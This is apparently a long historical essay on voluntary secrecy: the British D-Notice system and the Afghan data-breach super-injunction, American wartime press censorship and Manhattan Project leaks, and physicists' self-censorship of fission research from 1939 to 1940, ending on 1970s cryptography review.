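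Even if accurate, the 99% figure would be a poor measure of how well the code protects secrets. Most British newsrooms did not have Snowden's documents, so they had nothing to withhold. Protection depended on the few that did, and the first of them stayed away from the system. Sources who want publicity can also choose their editor, and they are likely to avoid one known for caution. A code can therefore have high average compliance and still fail to protect the most important secrets.

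### The Afghan data breach

In February 2022 someone working for the British government accidentally released the details of nearly 19,000 people who had applied to move to Britain from Afghanistan, many because they had helped British forces. The Taliban might kill these applicants if it obtained the data. The Ministry of Defence did not discover the leak until August 2023. Brooker (2025), in *Afghan data breach super injunction 'deeply disturbing' for press freedom*, reported that David Williams of the *Daily Mail* contacted the ministry about it on 17 August, and that Lewis Goodall, a podcast presenter at the broadcaster Global, did so five days later.

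Voluntary restraint worked at this stage. The DSMA Committee recorded that the journalist involved took the secretariat's advice not to publish. In *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, Chamberlain (2023), the judge who later took over the case, confirmed that the owners of the *Mail* and Global had both agreed to stay silent once the government explained the danger.

The government still went to court, because it worried that other outlets might obtain the material and wanted an order ready to serve on them without delay. It asked for an ordinary injunction, whose existence the press could have reported. On 1 September 2023 the duty judge instead granted a super-injunction, which made it unlawful to reveal even that there was an order. It applied to everyone who had notice of it, and as far as the court knew, no judge had granted one like it before.

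Ben Wallace, the defence secretary when the leak came to light, told MPs that he had considered a D-Notice, among other options. In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he also said that the ministry could simply have telephoned the journalists, since most "do not want to put people at risk". He had wanted a time-limited injunction but left office around the time of the application.

The government was right that the story would spread. A later judgment published by The National Archives shows that officials served the order on Larisa Brown, defence editor of *The Times*, shortly before a hearing in February 2024, and other journalists came across the story too. These journalists might well have held the story if the government had asked them to wait instead of using a court order. Sam Greenhill of the *Daily Mail* told MPs that secrecy had been right at first because so many lives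 were at risk, and Brown had spent years campaigning for Afghans who had worked with British troops. But a single refusal would have been enough to expose the breach.

The bigger difference was that an editor who accepts advice can reconsider when circumstances change, while an editor under a court order cannot lift it. In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the journalists described how they came to believe that the public should know, especially as a general election approached and ministers were secretly planning to spend billions of pounds on the consequences. By then, the order prevented them from publishing. The judge decided in May 2024 to lift it, but the government appealed and won, and the order lasted until 15 July 2025.

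The official members of the DSMA Committee still defend the order. The acting chairman said in November 2025 that it had allowed most of those at risk to be moved to safety. That is hard to reconcile with Brooker's report that almost 7,000 people had been relocated because of the breach, although some of the others at risk may have come under separate schemes. Goodall argued that the government had not originally intended to move many people and did so only because of the court proceedings. According to Brown, a later official review suggested that the order might have made the dataset more valuable to the Taliban.

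In July 2026, MPs on the Defence Committee concluded in *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026) that the breach had grown into "a wider failure of governance", and blamed prolonged secrecy and weak accountability, among other things, as Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026) reported.

The government obtained a gagging order even though a journalist had done what the secretary advised, which is awkward for the code. The secretary had no part in the application, and the ministry already knew about the story because the journalists had contacted it directly, so the case does not show that he broke a confidence. But he can promise only his own discretion, and an editor deciding whether to cooperate has to consider what the rest of the government might do. There is no sign so far that the episode put editors off. Media requests rose from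 18 to 21 in the half-year when the order became public, but a few editors could have stayed away without it showing in numbers this small.

### Officials who do not cooperate

The trouble over the Salisbury documentary arose because a department raised its concerns late. The same department, which would not brief the secretary about the decontamination footage, had declined the production company's invitation to contribute long before he became involved. It raised its concerns only during the final edits, through the Home Office. An earlier warning might have achieved little, since the footage was already online, but the secretary could have established that before the film was nearly finished.

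Slow reviews by officials can do similar damage. The *DSMA Autumn 2024 Minutes* (2024) record concern that government experts were taking so long to clear material that they might seriously disrupt publishers' schedules. Publishers who have waited months for an answer have good reason not to ask next time.

The committee can address failures of this kind. Its members responded to the Snowden affair by trying to build closer contacts with journalists, and after the Salisbury case its secretary briefed the department's staff on how to use the system. It can also redraft ambiguous notices. It has no comparable remedy when a foreign newspaper publishes or ministers decide to go to court.

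It also has little influence over the people who supply the secrets. In 2025 the secretary reported that members of the special forces were increasingly giving up their anonymity on purpose. He speculated that this might be connected with prosecutions over the Troubles in Northern Ireland and an inquiry into alleged unlawful killings in Afghanistan. The notice exists largely to protect people such as members of the special forces, but an editor who asks whether to print a soldier's name can do little for one who has already chosen to be known.

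## How did the American press keep secrets in the Second World War?

Unlike Britain, the United States relied on a voluntary press code during the Second World War. On December 19, 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship. He chose Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press, to run it. Price disliked censorship and thought that only people who shared his dislike should practise it.

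In *Secrets of Victory*, the fullest history of the Office of Censorship, Sweeney (2001) found that only one journalist, a broadcaster, ever broke the voluntary censorship code on purpose while knowing what it was for. But there were thousands of accidental violations, and the biggest secret of the war, the atomic bomb project, got into print and onto the air several times.

### The Code of Wartime Practices

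Price's office issued the Code of Wartime Practices in January 1942, as a five-page pamphlet for newspapers and magazines and a seven-page one for radio. Time magazine counted 105 subjects in it that editors should avoid, including war production, minefields, the president's travels and the weather. Peter Duffy writes in the Columbia Journalism Review that, because of the weather rule, a baseball announcer said the umpires had stopped the game for reasons he could not discuss.

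Editors could publish information on any restricted subject if an "appropriate authority" released it, usually a government department or a military commander. A later edition, the Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices For American Broadcasters* (1943), justified this exception on the grounds that the government was in the best position to decide when disclosure was timely. It also invited broadcasters to appeal to the office whenever officials outside the office made requests that seemed unreasonable.

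The exception kept Price out of military judgements that he was not qualified to make, but it made the code depend on officials, who were often indiscreet. In one year the office counted 78 violations that the army, the navy or other parts of the government had authorised. Officials could also withhold news for reasons unrelated to the war. Sweeney concludes that Roosevelt used the rule on presidential travel during the 1944 election campaign to hide his failing health from voters and to keep his wife from learning that he was meeting a former lover.

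### What happened to those who refused

The office had legal power to censor mail, cables and radio traffic that crossed the border. According to *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), anyone who evaded this censorship risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The staff peaked at 14,462 in February 1943, and most of them worked on mail and cables. The press and broadcasting divisions had only sixteen people each at the end of 1942.

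Newspapers faced nothing comparable. Price could write a stern letter, publicise the offence and leave the paper's rivals to complain. The *Los Angeles Times* was once angry at not getting a place on the president's train, and one of its Washington reporters telephoned to say that the paper would break the code that night and to ask what the penalty was. An official replied that the office would "sock the Times with everything we had". The office had very little power to punish the paper, but the paper backed down.

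The Espionage Act still applied to newspapers, but prosecuting them risked revealing more secrets. In June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the size of the Japanese force at Midway several days before the battle, which implied that the Americans had broken a Japanese code. The paper had not consulted the censors because its Washington bureau chief thought, correctly, that the story broke no rule. The censorship code did not yet cover enemy ships in enemy waters. A grand jury considered charges but did not indict, because navy officials would not testify for fear of revealing other secrets. Japan apparently missed the story and kept using the code, so a trial might well have done more damage than the article.

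Radio censorship was voluntary only as long as Price wanted it to be. In May 1942 the attorney general advised him that he had the legal power to control every commercial station in the country. Price declined to use it, and in his notes he called it a "club in the closet". He and his advisers kept the opinion secret, partly to avoid alarming broadcasters.

### How good is the evidence of compliance?

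The evidence of compliance is strongest for journalists who consulted the press division before publishing a doubtful item. Sweeney reports that in one year all of them did what it requested. Like the British figures, this finding excludes journalists who did not consult the division.

Sweeney also had to rely heavily on the office's own records, since all of its press and radio censors had died. He acknowledges that nobody can reconstruct the decisions that thousands of editors made on their own. His finding about deliberate violations depends on what journalists knew and intended, and those who had broken the code had good reason to claim ignorance. Still, so few journalists openly defied the code that their compliance is impressive, given that it carried no penalties.

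### Asking editors not to mention the atom

Physicists had begun to withhold their own papers on fission before the government took over, but popular magazines kept publishing articles about atomic energy. By March 1943 the army was building enormous plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and near Pasco in Washington State for the Manhattan Project, the secret effort to make an atomic bomb. Local newspapers were reporting the construction contracts, and the army asked Price for a complete news blackout.

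Nathaniel Howard, who ran the press division, replied that this was impossible. Much of the information came from public records, thousands of workers knew about the sites, and a ban would only make reporters curious. He suggested discreetly reminding editors in the two states of the code's clause on secret weapons. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought even this gave away too much.

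Officials took until late June to agree to write to every newspaper and radio station in the country, so that the request would not point to Tennessee or Washington. The army's intelligence chief whistled when he heard how many people would see it, and suggested hiding uranium in a list of harmless elements. The final request, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *media censorship* dates to June 28, 1943, asked editors to publish nothing about war experiments involving atomic energy, atom splitting, heavy water or cyclotrons. It also named nine substances, listing uranium between polonium and ytterbium.

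The decoys hid which element the government was using, but anyone who knew some physics could still see that it cared about atomic energy in wartime. This is what Bostrom called an attention hazard, and it is hard to avoid because editors cannot leave out a subject unless someone tells them what it is. McDaniel thought that thousands of people could have guessed the project's importance from the censors' warnings alone.

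Most editors did not guess what the request was meant to hide. The trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* later recalled that it "sounded like Greek". The AP asked about its purpose, and a censor admitted, after some prodding, that the War and Navy Departments were working on something. The broadcaster Walter Winchell threatened on air to "expose the whole business" unless the army gave him details. His network then agreed to show the censors any further script on the subject.

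According to *Editor & Publisher*, science writers had been discussing uranium and cyclotrons and stopped immediately, and a foreign intelligence service could have noticed the silence. The censors even persuaded the publishers of *Superman* to rework a story in which the hero withstood a bombardment from a cyclotron.

The censors gradually learned to suppress less. A military ban on all news of radar had convinced journalists that radar was important, and Price argued for relaxing the ban because the Axis powers already had radar. When the army tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, it announced that an ammunition dump had exploded. Groves's officers also wanted to stop newspapers from printing eyewitness accounts, but the censors persuaded them that suppressing news of an apparently routine accident would make journalists suspicious. The accounts appeared throughout New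 Mexico, and newspapers on the East Coast ignored them.

### The *Cleveland Press* and Arthur Hale

On March 13, 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published "Forbidden City", an article by its columnist Jack Raper. On holiday in New Mexico, he had heard about Los Alamos, the closed town where scientists were designing the bomb. Raper put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, described its armed guards and named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. He also repeated local guesses about its purpose, including poison gas, explosives and a beam that could stop aircraft engines.

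Raper's article did not mention atoms or any of the terms listed in the 1943 request. The code covered the location of plants making secret weapons, but Raper did not know that Los Alamos was one. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, nevertheless considers the article the most serious press leak of the project. A spy could have learned from it the laboratory's location and rough size, how closely the army guarded it, and that a theoretical physicist ran it.

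Officials could not recall the copies already sold in Cleveland, so they tried to keep other publications from picking up the story. Groves blocked syndication and follow-up articles, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from running a related piece on West Coast atom-smashing research. The head of security at Los Alamos thought Raper had simply combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*, and that nobody could have prevented it.

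Although the code had no penalties, Groves also looked for a way to punish Raper. Wellerstein, drawing on Patrick Washburn's 1990 history of the office and the bomb, writes that Groves thought about having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Wellerstein knows of no sign that the Axis powers used the article.

A radio leak was harder to contain. Arthur Hale told about two million listeners on the Mutual network that the army would split the atom and soon create a weapon, and he mentioned Pasco. Hale revealed both a place and its purpose, while Raper had revealed a place without knowing its purpose. The news service that prepared Hale's script had failed to check it against the code, and nobody had explained the rules to him. The military wanted to install censors in every radio station. Price's office talked it out of this and asked that all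 recordings of the broadcast be destroyed.

Even former censors could misread the rules. The *Minneapolis Morning Tribune* reported new controls on uranium sales and added that known explosives were "popgun affairs" beside the power of the atom. The paper's managing editor and one of the correspondents named in the item had worked in the press division. They argued that an official report on uranium counted as an appropriate authority, but their former colleagues disagreed.

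Groves's staff later listed 77 published references to the project and related subjects since the June 1943 request. Jack Lockhart, who had succeeded Howard, replied that the press had had thousands of opportunities to publish such references in that time. He had a point, but a single well-informed article could have done more harm than dozens of vague ones.

### Leaks that had nothing to do with the press

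The project's own security staff handled far more cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* takes its figure from the project's declassified official history. The figure covers investigations into "loose talk" and other disclosures of classified information to unauthorized people, most of them apparently accidental. Few of these cases involved a newspaper, and the figure does not show how many secrets reached an enemy. In one case, agents traced a series of alarming sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

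The most important leaks were deliberate and private. Officials writing the atomic bomb project's history in 1944 wrongly believed that they had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Soviet agents and sympathisers had penetrated the project, as Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

These spies had inside sources and did not need newspapers, so even perfect compliance by the press would not have stopped them. Editors' restraint closed only one route to the information, and it was most useful against enemies who had no better one. Price called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, but Moscow knew about it even though most newspaper readers did not.

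### The balloon bombs

When the code first appeared, *Time* objected that censorship was a greater sacrifice for the public than for the press. The clearest example came in January 1945, when Price asked editors not to report the bomb-carrying balloons that Japan had been sending across the Pacific since late 1944. The silence helped because Japan could not tell whether the balloons were doing any damage and kept spending money on a nearly useless weapon.

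But the silence also left people in the western states without a public warning. In May 1945 a balloon bomb in Oregon killed five children on a Sunday school picnic and their minister's pregnant wife. Sweeney thinks the news blackout may have contributed to the deaths.

The army then arranged for people to read a warning aloud in schools and civic clubs, while newspapers still printed nothing. Children repeated garbled versions at home, and callers told a newspaper in St. Paul, Minnesota, that parts of San Francisco had been wiped out. Price told the army that he would expose the campaign himself unless it made a public statement. An admiral tried to block the statement, but the army and navy published one later that month. Price had kept the secret for four months, but he pushed harder than any other official to end the secrecy once it was doing more harm than good.

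### Why it worked as well as it did

Sweeney thinks public support for the war was perhaps the most important reason for the office's success. Editors knew who the enemy was and could see how reporting a ship's departure might get sailors killed. Only about one in ten Americans thought the censorship was too strict. But Price had most of his trouble in the first two years, before victory seemed assured, and Sweeney doubts that support would have held if the war had gone badly.

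McDaniel counts more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and 925 commercial radio stations. But much of the national news passed through three wire services and four radio networks, so the censors could often stop a story with a few telephone calls. When a general in Tennessee told reporters about secret work on a weapon that might end the war, the AP sent the story to its subscribers. The censors heard about it within the hour, because a Knoxville newspaper called to ask whether it could publish. The AP withdrew the story, and most papers removed it, some after their presses had started.

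Price's background helped too, since he knew hundreds of journalists. He told his staff to make suggestions rather than give orders, and he resisted the military when its demands were unreasonable. He also understood that editors would accept a restriction as long as it applied to their competitors as well. Editors also had reason to fear what might replace him, because several officials wanted compulsory censorship and the Justice Department had drafted a law to punish the publication of war secrets.

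Finally, everyone knew that the arrangement would end with the war. Price had promised to close it down as soon as possible, and he cancelled the code within a day or so of Japan's surrender. The army and the White House asked whether he would have journalists keep censoring themselves about the atomic bomb after his office closed, and he refused. Few dangerous findings come with such an obvious date for lifting restrictions, and the physics of the bomb was just as sensitive after the surrender.

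In 1962 President Kennedy asked Price to take the job again if the Cuban missile crisis led to war. According to EBSCO (2023), the cooperation between press and government did not carry over to later conflicts.

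## Can scientists hold back findings without a government?

American editors kept quiet about atomic research at their government's request, but physicists had begun earlier on their own. In the spring of 1939, a few tried to stop the publication of research on nuclear fission and failed within weeks. American physicists tried again in 1940 and succeeded. By then France was falling, a respected scientific body was making the request, and most foreign competitors had stopped publishing.

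### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, when nobody knew how to start one. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he wanted to make money from his patents.

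News of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it, reached New York in January 1939. Nobody had yet measured how many new neutrons each split released. If there were enough, they could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" As Szilard later told it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

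In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed what followed from letters and interviews. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He explained the danger and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in print that fission releases neutrons.

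The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, estimated about two neutrons per fission, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also expected Joliot to agree to withhold results if the Americans stayed silent, since he would otherwise be sharing his results without seeing theirs.

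On March 31 Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the submission date would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts so that they could keep building on one another's work.

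Many physicists agreed quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined, as did a group doing related work at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its papers. He apparently did not post it at once. These promises were never really tested, because the plan collapsed about a week after the cable.

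### Why Joliot refused

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. He and his colleagues also thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed money to develop it and might have trouble raising the money if someone else published first.

The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. One of them, Szilard, had only a three-month guest appointment at Columbia and was paying for his research with borrowed money, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

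A news agency's mistake made matters worse. In February the agency, Science Service, had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These were stray neutrons that appeared seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction. But in March the agency said the French discovery confirmed the Carnegie result. The French very likely saw this, and it would have looked as though the Americans were already publishing the secret and taking the credit. Around April 5 they cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", citing the Carnegie story. Szilard explained that the Carnegie work was harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he favoured publishing now.

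In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, Smyth gives a slightly different reason. He blames a letter in the *Physical Review* that its authors had submitted before all the Americans joined the agreement. In both versions, Joliot had grounds to think that the Americans were not honoring the agreement.

The French assumed that laboratories everywhere were trying to count the neutrons, but only the Columbia group was running a similar experiment. The two laboratories could perhaps have kept the number secret for a while if each had known that the other was its only rival.

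At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of the physics department, made the decision and concluded that secrecy was hopeless. By Szilard's account, he did so partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results and took this as proof that they had leaked, but Szilard had told the man in confidence.

### What the April paper set off

On April 22, *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

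Officials in Germany and Britain were at work on uranium within a week (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which arranged a conference for April 29. The official in charge banned exports of uranium compounds. Two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote separately to the German War Office about a possible explosive. When war broke out, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to fission. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College alerted the government, and by April 26 a minister was asking colleagues to secure Belgian uranium.

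The timing leaves little doubt that the paper prompted these efforts, but how long silence would have delayed them is less clear. The March papers had already revealed that fission releases neutrons, and newspapers were speculating about enormous explosions. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. The novelist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, argued that there was no secret, because every large laboratory would get the same results. He probably overstated the point, since counting the neutrons took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. The plan also needed to last only until September, when war broke out and scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway.

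Some physicists tried to judge the danger for themselves. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, at Birmingham, hesitated over publishing a paper on critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. He went ahead because he thought a bomb would require large quantities of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that nobody expected to be able to separate. The following spring he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, so his reason for publishing no longer held.

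### A withheld paper and a published one

Fission papers kept appearing in the still-neutral United States after September 1939. President Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, and Szilard hoped that it would also organise secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and the government would do nothing.

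By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He was also using it as leverage, having proposed to publish it unless the government acted on fission. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper, "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner argued that ordinary uranium would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn, in several steps, into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He thought the idea too speculative to do harm, but he asked Szilard whether to publish. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official policy existed, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to wait.

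On June 15 the same journal published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step in Turner's process. According to Weart, they had not connected their work with fission. Turner's idea stayed secret, but anyone who thought of it independently could now read experimental evidence that its first step worked.

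McMillan and Abelson were not defying a request for silence when they published their letter. They could have known to withhold it only if they had recognized its significance or shown it to someone who did. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the episode helped convince Americans that someone should review papers before publication.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had heard about the problem from Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist. In the spring of 1940 he proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set one up to cover all research of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He wrote to journal editors without waiting for instructions.

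Editors who were unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually mailed it to his subcommittee, who advised on whether it was safe to publish. He then told the editor what they had decided. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers. Sensitive ones were withheld, but a small number of researchers could still see them. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of their authors' public spirit.

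*Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975) records Breit's memories of the committee. Some colleagues were sceptical at first, and one later admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. Breit described the subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. The people he consulted had no official clearance. Because others were prejudiced against Szilard, Breit left him off the committee, although Szilard had argued longest for a system of this kind.

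Physicists changed their minds mainly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". It also helped that the request now came from the National Research Council and that American physicists had less reason to fear that someone in Paris or London would publish first.

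The arrangement spread well beyond physics. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, 237 journals were cooperating with the main committee within a year. Smyth congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation". He was hardly impartial, having joined the government's uranium work in 1941, but there are other signs that the system worked. According to a review in Inference of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, when a Berkeley group discovered plutonium in December 1940, it wrote to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war.

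The committee did not hide its existence. TIME reported the academy's announcement of "voluntary censorship" and the *Physical Review*'s change from two issues a month to one. By 1942 technical journals were as much as 50 per cent thinner, according to TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942). Much of this was because nearly three-quarters of physicists were by then working on military problems and had little to publish. Still, an enemy could have noticed the change, just as it could have noticed the science writers' later silence about uranium.

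Smyth lists Briggs, a government official, among the members of Breit's subcommittee, so Weart is not quite right that physicists carried out the procedure with no government participation. The procedure was also more voluntary for editors than for authors. An author who disagreed with Breit would have had to find a journal that was not cooperating, and nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*.

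The scientists did not control the secrecy for long. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943 from individual restraint to censorship by the journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials, and finally to army control. The scientists who started the secrecy had expected it to be temporary.

### Did silence about carbon slow the Germans?

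The best-known claim for the physicists' silence concerns carbon. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water works well but was scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, but nobody knew for sure how many neutrons it absorbed. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it after Pegram later asked him to.

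In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project settled on heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure for carbon's neutron absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. They translated the German reports and recalculated the results. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, and Fermi and Anderson's unpublished figure for carbon was 3.0. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, had predicted exactly that number in 1939. (Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it partly through an experimental error.)

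Bothe tested Heisenberg's prediction with graphite from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in quantity. He measured a neutron absorption of 7.5, close to the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Much of the excess came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning some of the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during the burning. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was equally puzzled by the missing boron.

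If Bothe had seen the American figure, he might have suspected his graphite instead of Heisenberg's theory. But by April another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron anyway. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. The army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it still rejected carbon because it considered a purer grade practically impossible to make.

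American firms made graphite pure enough for a reactor largely because they had better raw material. A company in Pennsylvania had found an unusually clean petroleum coke, and the government gave graphite for the reactor priority over other war production. Germany had stopped importing American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of every kind of coke. In 1947 a Siemens manager claimed that the firm could have supplied a little purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of a heat treatment, which would not have removed the boron.

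Park and colleagues were mainly challenging the story that Bothe's blunder kept Germany from building a reactor, but their evidence also weakens the case for American secrecy. Publishing the American figure could have saved the Germans a few months of confusion, but it could not have given them clean coke.

The silence also hurt the Allies. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in 1940 still committed to heavy water, and British scientists followed their lead. Weart thinks the carbon measurement could have changed their direction too. Under Szilard's 1939 plan, cooperating laboratories in England would have received the manuscript.

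*New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems fair, but it doesn't make withholding the figure a mistake, since nobody at Columbia in 1940 could have known how impure German graphite was.

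### Who pays for restraint

One group's refusal ended the 1939 agreement. Once Joliot had decided to publish, anyone who stayed silent would lose credit without keeping anything secret. Wigner had foreseen this when he asked the British for help, writing that American scientists were willing to cooperate but knew they might lose out if scientists elsewhere published and they did not. The French had the same worry about the Americans, and neither side could check what the other was doing. A finding is also more likely to be published when more groups have it.

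Recording the date of each paper would have settled arguments over who came first. But scientists, especially early in their careers, also need publications to find jobs or raise money, often long before a secret is safe to release. Fermi already had a Nobel Prize when he withheld the carbon figure, but Anderson was a graduate student when Szilard persuaded him to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

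Szilard seems to have learned from the objections of younger physicists at Columbia. When he asked Briggs's committee to deal with secrecy, he wrote that for a physicist without a reputation, not publishing was "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation. He suggested supplementing such a physicist's university salary, possibly from a special fund. The extra pay would not have helped the physicist get his next job unless future employers could learn what the unpublished work was worth. Nothing in the record suggests that the committee took up the idea.

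Government money eventually met part of the need. In November 1940 Columbia received a $40,000 federal contract for its uranium research, so its physicists no longer had to publish to attract funds, as the French had felt they must. But the contract also made them dependent on the government. Authors could still rely only on Breit's promise for credit, and in 1945 Smyth was hoping that at least some of their papers could be published after the war.

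## What happened when cryptography and virus papers were reviewed before publication?

Cryptographers and virologists in the United States have tried prepublication review in peacetime. The cryptographers' scheme began as a two-year trial in the early 1980s and was still running in the mid-1990s. Its reviewers seldom objected to a paper. In 2011, a government board asked two journals to leave out parts of two papers on bird flu. The board reversed itself about three months later, and the journals published both papers in full.

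### The conflicts of 1977 to 1980

Until the mid-1970s, the NSA had American cryptography largely to itself. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists the government's worries that open research could make both jobs harder. Foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA could not break, or notice that their existing codes were weak. Published work might also expose weaknesses in American codes, some of which ran on equipment dating from shortly after the Second World War.

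But secrecy also harmed security, because banks and businesses needed good encryption. *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, by the mathematician Susan Landau, gives the example of the Soviet Union's record grain purchases of 1972 and 1973. Soviet agents had learned what they needed by listening to unencrypted telephone calls to and from the US Department of Agriculture.

The first clash came in 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote from his home address to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that the talks might break the law on arms exports, which treated some cryptography as a munition. The institute held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters if necessary. The government took no action, and a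 Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

The next intervention was an official order in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not say why, how long the order would last, or whether he could appeal. The government lifted the order within months, after public protests.

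*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) records that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature. But he had personally approved a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler after his own reviewers disagreed, on the principle that "we should err on the side of national security." The government later lifted that order too.

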